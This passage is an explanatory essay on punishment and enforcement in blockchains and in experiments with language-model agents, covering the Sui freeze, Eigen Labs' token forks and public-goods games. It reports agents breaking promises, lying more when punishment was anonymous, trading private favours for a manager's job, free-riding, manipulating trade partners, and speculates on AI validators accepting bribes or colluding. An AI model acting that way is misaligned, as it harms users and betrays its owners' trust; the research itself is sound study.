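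Returning the stolen money required changing Sui's code, not just ignoring the thief's transactions. Mysten Labs, a company that develops Sui, proposed code that would let a chosen transaction skip the usual signature check, but withdrew the proposal within hours after people objected. The Sui Foundation then organized a vote on a narrower upgrade, which would let a specified address act for the thief's two accounts, in one specified transaction per account.

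Validators voted in proportion to their stakes, and the foundation excluded its own stake. Holders could take part by moving their stake to a validator they agreed with. Voting opened on 27 May, and Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that it ended on 29 May with less than 1 percent against. Validators with 90.9 percent of the stake had voted yes. The upgrade would move the money to a wallet with six keys, divided equally among Cetus, the foundation and a security auditor. Any four keys could release the money. Cetus planned to cover the remaining losses from its treasury and a loan from the foundation.

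The rules required more than half of the stake to vote and more votes for than against, so about a quarter of the stake could have approved the seizure in a much closer vote.

Punishment took little effort here, because the validators only had to edit a file and then vote. Users didn't have to choose between two chains, unlike Ethereum's users in 2016 after the theft from the DAO, an investment fund run by software. Jakobson recalls that the decision to reverse that theft split the community and created Ethereum Classic.

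The critics mostly accepted that the money was stolen, but they worried about what validators would do with the same power later, especially if a regulator demanded it. Blockworks also reports doubts about how freely validators had chosen. Each needed a bond of 30 million SUI, then worth about $114 million, so a suggestion from the foundation could be hard to refuse. Marc Zeller, who leads governance at the lending service Aave, wrote that Aave would never deploy on Sui, an example of exit used as a sanction against the punishers.

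Aryan Sheikhalian of the investment firm CMT Digital criticized the habit of freezing first and making rules later. But he told Jakobson that the vote didn't threaten decentralization, because such decisions are what social consensus is for. He would have objected if the validators had acted at a government's request. This distinction is reasonable but hard to enforce, because a missing transaction looks the same on the chain whatever the validators' reason for omitting it.

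The freeze also gives some evidence about how validators might come to expect one another to join a cartel, which Chung and Liu-Zhang's theorem leaves open. On Sui, validators started refusing the same transactions soon after the theft, with a well-known organization to coordinate them. Many of them would surely have refused to help steal money, but getting them to act together was not hard in practice.

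### Forks as a routine remedy

If users can fork the chain to punish offences that software can't prove, people who build services on Ethereum may be tempted to rely on such forks. Buterin warned against this in *Don't Overload Ethereum's Consensus* (2023). He had no basic objection to other services reusing validators' stakes, but he opposed services counting on Ethereum's users to fork the whole chain if something goes wrong. The users would then have to judge disputes that have nothing to do with Ethereum, and an unclear case could split them.

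Eigen Labs agrees that such demands would overload Ethereum and proposes forking a separate token, EIGEN, instead. It is meant for faults that "any two reasonable, observant humans" would recognize but a smart contract can't verify. For example, a service that reports prices might claim that one bitcoin is worth one dollar. Anybody can see that this is wrong, but a program on the chain can't independently check the price.

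Slashing whoever disagrees with the majority doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest majority could then slash the honest minority. A fixed committee of judges could be dishonest too. Eigen Labs would instead leave the judgment to everyone who might hold the token.

Operators stake EIGEN to provide a service. Anyone who thinks some operators have cheated can create a new version of the token that leaves out those operators' stake. Holders and exchanges then decide which version to treat as the real one. The challenger has to burn some of the old tokens, which discourages frivolous accusations. The challenger gets them back in the new version and earns a reward if people accept that version.

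Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, the challenger burns 10, and a successful challenge earns a reward of 5. A challenge is then worth making only if its chance of success is above two thirds. Successful challengers are paid for their accusations, and Eigen Labs expects the people harmed by the fault to be the most eager to make them.

The plan also rewards people for switching. If the new version leaves out 100 of the 1,000 tokens, each remaining token's share of the total grows by about 11 percent. But someone still has to judge the accusation carefully, and holders receive the same gain if they simply follow others without examining the evidence.

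Token holders would gain from a confiscation even if the accused validator were innocent. The experiment on profitable punishment raised the same worry about people who earn money by fining others, guilty or not. Holders have a reason to be fair, because operators will not stake a token whose holders confiscate at will, but that reason is weaker for holders who plan to sell soon.

Forking only the token also creates practical problems. Ethereum continues unchanged, so lending services and other smart contracts have no way to determine which version of the token is real. Eigen Labs therefore divides the token in two, one for staking and one for everything else, so that people who aren't paying attention can claim the right version later. In the simplest design, this depends on an honest governing body to pick the version and an honest security council to oversee the staking contract. More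 elaborate designs try to remove both. CoinDesk's *The Protocol* (2024) reported in May that the forking system was still unfinished.

### When the majority punishes the honest

A majority can punish validators that have done nothing wrong. If a cartel leaves honest validators' votes out of its blocks, those validators appear offline and can lose money for inactivity. They may also be the only ones willing to record evidence against the cartel.

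A fork can also hurt innocent people. Large staking companies hold coins for customers who have no part in running the validators. If such a company joined a cartel, a fork that deleted its stake would take its customers' money. They would have good reason to oppose the fork, however guilty the company was.

Experiments show that people do punish good behaviour when they can. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) repeated Fehr and Gächter's game with 1,120 students in 16 places, again giving each player 20 tokens a round, but kept each group together for ten rounds with fines and ten without. They call it "antisocial punishment" when a player fines someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

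Antisocial punishment occurred everywhere, but far more in some places than in others. Fines raised the average contribution in Boston from 9.3 to 18 tokens. In Athens, where antisocial punishment was common, contributions averaged 6.4 tokens without fines and 5.7 with them. Fines made no significant difference in five of the 16 places. The more antisocial punishment a place had, the less people there contributed, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

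Revenge partly explains why people fined good contributors. Players never learned who had fined them, but a low contributor could guess it was one of the high contributors. Across the whole sample, people fined good contributors more after being fined themselves. This antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker.

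Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside effective formal institutions and isn't a good substitute for them. That is discouraging for social slashing, which users need most when formal enforcement has already failed. The comparison is limited because it rests on correlations among 16 groups of students who, unlike blockchain users, couldn't leave the game or discuss whom to punish.

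Still, the events on Steem followed a similar pattern of retaliation. The witnesses took away the voting rights of Sun's coins because of what he might do, before he had replaced anyone. He responded by replacing the witnesses, and they and their supporters then built a chain without his company. Each side thought it was punishing an offender, and no one outside the dispute had the authority to decide which was right.

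## Experiments in which AI agents are policed by rules, peers or contracts

AI agents may not punish the way people do. Since 2025, researchers have put agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, into games much like Ann's. Researchers can learn whether agents will punish at their own expense if the agents have to pay to impose fines, but when the game's software enforces the rules, they learn only how agents behave under honest enforcement.

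### Agents that fine one another

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens, chose between a group that allowed fines and rewards and one that didn't, and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members.

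Agents in the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and fining other agents. Each token spent gave another agent either a reward of 1 or a fine of 3. Agents got new labels every round, so they could hardly build reputations or take revenge.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 1.66 |
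| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Llama matched the human contributions while giving about 17 rewards for every fine. Rewards are easier to afford, since two agents that reward each other equally lose nothing, whereas a fine costs the pair four tokens.

The agents' payoffs give a rough estimate of how much they spent on fines. At their average contribution, Llama agents would have earned about 51 tokens each per round without fines, but they earned about 47. Each token spent on fines reduces the group's total earnings by four, so these agents spent about one token each per round. By the same calculation, o3-mini at medium effort spent about as much and GPT-4o almost nothing. However, the Llama, DeepSeek and GPT-4o groups had almost no free-riders, so their low spending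 doesn't mean that agents were leaving the punishment to others.

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69 percent of the time and usually avoided the group with sanctions. The explanation it gave in one round was that contributing nothing would maximize its payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation, although some reasoning models they tested rarely or never free-rode.

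In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave small models the game that Herrmann and colleagues had given their students. Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model, and every size contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less when fines were available. In the human results Teo uses for comparison, fines raised the average contribution in the final round from 3 tokens to 15.2.

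The agents often punished the wrong targets. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more tended to be punished more. Only the largest model clearly directed its fines at low contributors. Revenge partly explained this pattern among the students, but it doesn't among the agents, because being fined in one round had almost no relation to fining others in the next. Teo suggests that the models reflexively target the most conspicuous contributor from the start. That fits two of the three sizes, but at the third, agents mostly fined low contributors in the first round and high contributors later.

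These results may reflect the limits of small models more than the effects of punishment. Teo finds that the models barely adjust to what happens during a game, and a fine can't deter an agent that doesn't react to it. The software also recorded any answer it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, so the agents may have chosen to punish more often than it recorded.

Validators would have to enforce rules in disputes that don't concern them. In *Outraged AI* (2025), a model saw how one player had divided money with another and could pay to punish the first player, though the division didn't affect the model. It judged 60 such cases at ten different costs. According to the paper's title, the models put emotion ahead of cost, which would make them more like Fehr and Gächter's angry participants than like o1-mini.

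### A marketplace with eight sets of rules

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared fines with several alternatives in a simulated market. The 18 agents all ran DeepSeek-V3 and were instructed to maximize their own gains. Each could produce one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gained 3 from each unit of the other two goods it consumed. An agent that made two units and swapped each for a good it needed therefore had a net gain of 4. Agents could also accept another agent's goods and deliver nothing in return.

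The market ran once under each set of rules, for 200 rounds each time. Four hostile traders, programmed to always cheat, joined in round 51, four more in round 101 and another eight in round 151. By the end, they made up 16 of the 34 traders. Each score is the sum of the original agents' average gain in each round.

| Rules | What agents or software could do | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
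| Mediation | Let software carry out a swap | 359 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Cut links to cheats and request new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Governance | Software fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication alone | Send private and public messages | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Sign deals with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | See a trust score for everyone | 283 | 1,105 |
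| Court | Pay 1 to file a complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Pay 1 to take 3 from another agent | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen blame the last-place result on second-order free-riding, meaning that agents left sanctions to others. But if nobody had used sanctions, the market would have worked much like the one with communication alone and should have earned about as much. In the first 50 rounds, before any hostile trader had arrived, it scored 189, while the communication-only market scored 318.

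The agents may have punished too much. The difference of 129 is about 2.6 per agent per round. Each unit spent on a sanction takes 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, so the difference would have disappeared if each agent had spent about 0.65 less per round on sanctions. That amount is plausible, and there was nobody to punish except the original agents.

Free-riding also explains the later scores poorly. A failure to punish cheats should have done more damage as the number of cheats grew from none to 16, but the sanctions market trailed the communication market by similar amounts in the four successive periods (129, 135, 137 and 123).

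A simple collapse in trade probably doesn't explain the low earnings under sanctions either. Agents completed the fewest trades under contracts (2,717, compared with 12,563 under communication alone), yet the contracts market earned much more than the sanctions market. The average size of a trade could have differed, however.

Ng and Shen count trades, contracts and some of the hostile messages, but they don't say how many sanctions the agents imposed or whom the agents punished, so overuse of sanctions is only a possibility. Agents may also have cheated more, or become warier of useful trades, when they knew that others could punish them anonymously.

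Ng and Shen say that fees and the risk of a penalty for false complaints kept agents from using the court. But the market with the court was already 112 behind before the hostile traders came, so perhaps just having the option to punish changed how the agents traded.

Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. In a later test, Ng and Shen gave the hostile traders crude instructions for sabotage, yet the original agents' score under mediation rose by 14 percent. If single runs can vary this much, we can learn little from the ranking of the middle five. The gap of 524 between communication and sanctions is harder to attribute to chance.

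Communication alone worked surprisingly well. Even when nearly half the traders were hostile, the original agents earned only 11 percent less than at the start. They could see how each partner had behaved and warn one another publicly. They could also reject offers from known cheats and, like Panchanathan and Boyd's Shunners, lost nothing by doing so.

### Enforcement by the game itself

Under mediation, agents voted on rules for a software mediator and could then hand a trade over to it. If both sides did, the mediator exchanged the goods and neither could cheat. Agents used the mediator for 57.8 percent of trades. Ng and Shen report no cheating in the other trades and suggest that having the option of mediation discouraged it.

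The researchers then tried to break the arrangement with hostile traders run by a language model. The most damaging of the six sets of instructions given to these traders lowered the score by 13.3 percent, to 1,350. Traders following it mentioned genuine past trades to an agent, then claimed that the agent's partner was giving someone else better terms, which the agent couldn't check. The hostile traders could also vote on the mediator's rules, but they couldn't bribe the mediator.

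The mediator charges nothing, never ignores a request and can't keep the goods. Its success isn't evidence about validators, who have their own income and choose which transactions to include. The success of the honest punishment fund in the Sigmund model isn't evidence about them either.

Ng and Shen took their mediator design from *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues. They report that the benchmark compared repeated play, reputation, contracts and mediation across four social dilemmas and six families of models. All the models defected when none of these mechanisms was in place, and contracts and mediation worked best. In Ng and Shen's version, the agents choose the rules, but the software that applies them gains nothing from the outcome.

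The governance rules come from *Institutional AI*, a 2026 paper by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues on collusion in markets. Their "governance graph" has one program that watches for suspicious behaviour and another that moves offenders through a fixed series of penalties. In Ng and Shen's version, an agent that cheats in more than 40 percent of its trades over five rounds gets a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6, and finally a suspension. The programs can't shirk or take a bribe, but a company that ran them for a real market could do both by switching off the monitor or giving it false data.

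Penalties may not prevent every breach, even when software always collects them. Under the marketplace's contract rules, agents broke 708 of the 3,330 signed contracts that came due, although the penalty for each breach was 6, twice the value of a traded unit.

Contracts did better in a two-player game described in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026). Two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. Each player starts with chips of mostly one colour, so it may need the other to supply chips for some of its moves. They can promise to do this, but without a contract nothing enforces the promise. On average, players failed to supply chips for 32 percent of the moves they had promised to cover. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B, though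 some players had run out of chips.

In one version, the players negotiated which squares each would pay for. Another model, acting as judge, wrote the deal in a form that software could execute, and both players had to approve it. The software then transferred the chips automatically. The players' average joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum.

In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the negotiation on every turn to decide whether the agreement covered a move. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79 percent of the time with the executable contract, 61 percent with no contract and 46 percent with the ordinary-language one. Wyse and colleagues report that the judge was highly accurate. They attribute the poor result to players who thought the agreement was enough and turned down further trades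 they needed.

The judge earns nothing and the players can't pay it, so the experiment doesn't test bribery. But the judge reads whatever the players write. In a real dispute, one of them might try to word the negotiation so that the judge later rules in its favour.

### A manager who can make deals

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the job of enforcement to an AI agent. Five agents receive 20 tokens each round, and whatever they contribute is multiplied by 1.6 and shared. One of them, the manager, sees what everyone gave and can spend up to 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent comes out of the manager's own earnings and takes three from the agent fined or gives three to the agent rewarded. In most versions, the agents elect a manager every five rounds, after campaign speeches and private messages.

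A self-interested manager has some reason to punish. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens gains 13.6, and the manager can pay 5 to fine it 15. If the offender then contributes fully, the manager gains 6.4 in each later round. The manager's position is like Ann's in a small, lasting group.

Managers made contributions much more common. Grok 3 contributed something in only 16 percent of cases without a manager and in every case with one. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 0 percent to between 56 and 76 percent, depending on how the group chose its manager, but the model still often broke its promises. However, Seyedin and colleagues count a contribution of even a single token as cooperation.

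When the manager earned a salary of 5 tokens a round, more agents offered private deals to win or keep the job. Without the salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen made such offers, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 turns. With it, their rates rose to 23.8 and 26, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also made offers, but GPT-4o still made none.

Becker and Stigler's theory predicts that higher pay keeps enforcers honest only if they lose it when they misbehave. These managers faced little risk of that, since groups made up of a single model held 27 elections without replacing a manager, and mixed groups replaced theirs only 8.3 percent of the time.

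This experiment comes closer than the others to testing a corruptible AI enforcer. It shows that agents will use private channels to trade on an official position, but they traded favours for votes, so it doesn't establish how often a manager would take money to overlook an offence. Small differences between conditions should also be treated with caution, because with no manager and no communication, Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another that appears to have had the same rules.

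| Experiment | Who enforces? | Could the enforcer shirk? | Could an offender bribe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues; Teo | The agents | Yes | No, agents can't make offers |
| Ng and Shen, sanctions | The agents | Yes | Perhaps, through messages and trades |
| Ng and Shen, mediation and governance | The game's software | No | No |
| Wyse and colleagues | Software and a judge model | The judge could make mistakes | No, players can't pay the judge |
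| Seyedin and colleagues | An agent acting as manager | Yes | Yes, through private deals |

### Commitments without a trusted mediator

Before most of these experiments, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that research on cooperation among AI agents often assumes a trustworthy mediator, but real mediators exploit their position. They proposed studying decentralized commitment devices, which let agents make binding commitments through cryptography and a network of computers instead of a single trusted party. Smart contracts are the main example.

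A mediator who runs an auction can raise the price dishonestly when the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are 10 and 6, an auctioneer who sees both can add a fake bid of 9.99 and collect 9.99 instead of 6. Decentralization doesn't automatically prevent this, since a block producer can profit in similar ways from the pending transactions it sees.

If agents need to know what program another agent is running, but its owner wants to keep the program secret, a mediator could inspect it and vouch for it. Sun and colleagues warn that the mediator could take a bribe to lie, at no risk, because no single agent could prove the lie. *p* would then be zero in the payoff inequality for validators.

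A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran as promised, but in 2023 this was practical only for fairly small AI models, such as GPT-2, and took 10 to 20 times the usual computing time. The more common method, used in optimistic rollups, needs less computation and penalizes violations that somebody catches. A large enough gain can make the penalty worth risking. Sun and colleagues mention an attack that exploited such unequal payoffs and caused a loss of $20 million.

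Researchers called for experiments that expose AI agents to the incentives found on real blockchains. Later tests of contracts and mediation in the marketplace and the board game took up the idea of binding commitments, but the software that enforced them was designed to do so faithfully.

### Checking an action before it happens

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes preventing breaches instead of punishing them. An agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which controls the agent's access to payments, documents and other tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and refuses the action if the proof fails.

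In the example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. It may spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The proof that an action follows these rules has to cover every result the tool's description allows, including possible fees, and anything the agent can't see. If the agent has already committed €900, it can prove that a booking capped at €1,000 stays within the budget, but it can't prove this for one capped at €1,200, so that booking never happens.

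The untrusted agent does most of the work, since a proof can be hard to find but is easy to check. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold whatever the agent's goals, even if a malicious message has hijacked it. This guarantee doesn't depend on anyone catching the agent afterwards.

The method works well against forbidden acts, but free-riding is usually a failure to act. The Airlock can't make an agent clean a dataset, though it can withhold payment until the agent proves that it has finished. In the travel example, the Airlock holds €300 for the agency and releases it once the agent proves that the bookings and visa are in place.

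The same idea would help the five agents with the dataset. Their contract returned each deposit unless someone reported a breach, so each agent could leave the reporting to the others. If the contract returned a deposit only after proof of delivery, an agent that wanted its money back would submit the evidence itself. But whoever controls the record could then harm an honest agent by leaving out its proof.

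The guarantee holds only if the Airlock's software and proof checker work, the tool descriptions cover everything the tools can do, and the records match the outside world. The contract must also match what the parties intend. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates to match.

Somebody also has to run the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a third party that both sides trust, but they say the parties can "check what runs, not who runs it" through remote attestation, in which hardware provides evidence of which software a computer is running. If the hardware is secure, this limits what a dishonest operator can do unnoticed.

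The proofs guarantee that the agent won't break the rules, but not that the operator will keep the service available or that a payment request will go through. If the travel contract expires after 30 days, the family gets its €300 back, so a dishonest family could gain by paying the operator less than €300 to cut off the agency's agent until the deadline. The operator would then be acting much like a validator that takes money to leave out a transaction.

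### AI agents as validators

A validator's owner might let an AI agent run the validator's software and look for extra income. If the agent took every profitable offer, the validator would no longer refuse cheap bribes on principle, and such refusals protect Ethereum's newest blocks.

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that a briber with 10 percent of the stake can displace a block if about 48 percent of the other validators accept the bribe. If one popular AI agent ran half of the other validators, a company's decision about how to train it could determine whether the attack worked. People who run their own validators would presumably vary more in how they respond to a bribe.

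Training could also make agents refuse to collude. GPT-4o made no deals for the manager's job even when it came with a salary, and Haiku 4.5 nearly always kept its promises to pay for moves. Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues that incomplete contracts always leave self-interested agents short of the best outcome for the group. Agents that also give weight to the group's welfare can close this gap. A validator that turned down two cents to protect other users would be doing this on a small scale.

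It is less clear that such a disposition would last. Most of the models in Seyedin and colleagues' experiment lied more when punishment was anonymous, including GPT-4o, whose rate of broken promises rose from 0 to 2.4 percent. None of these experiments offered a bribe to an AI validator, and they mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind current models.

Owners may not want agents that refuse bribes. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that people can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human representative's. An owner who compares staking returns would see that agents that accept bribes earn slightly more. If owners copy whoever earns most, as players do in the evolutionary models, refusal could disappear even though it reduces each owner's earnings very little. A large staking company with a reputation to protect might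 still prefer an agent that refuses.

Using many copies of one model also weakens designs that need only one honest participant. Suppose a contract has ten watchers, and each has a 50 percent chance of refusing a bribe. The chance that all ten accept is about 0.1 percent if they decide independently, but 50 percent if they are copies that always make the same choice.

AI agents may also form cartels without an explicit agreement. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of similar behaviour at German petrol stations after 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms stop trying aggressive strategies after a few bad results and settle into a safer pattern. Validators have a different task, so this doesn't prove that they would collude, but it suggests another way they might come to expect one another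 to join a cartel.

Agents that can read one another's code can form such expectations more directly. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither cheated. Suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and cheats otherwise. Both then cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. A cartel of validators could use the same method to exclude infiltrators who promise to join an attack and then back out.

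Honest validators could also publish code that refuses every bribe. Users would still need evidence that a validator was running that code and not a version that accepts bribes. If they relied on a mediator to confirm this, a briber could pay the mediator.
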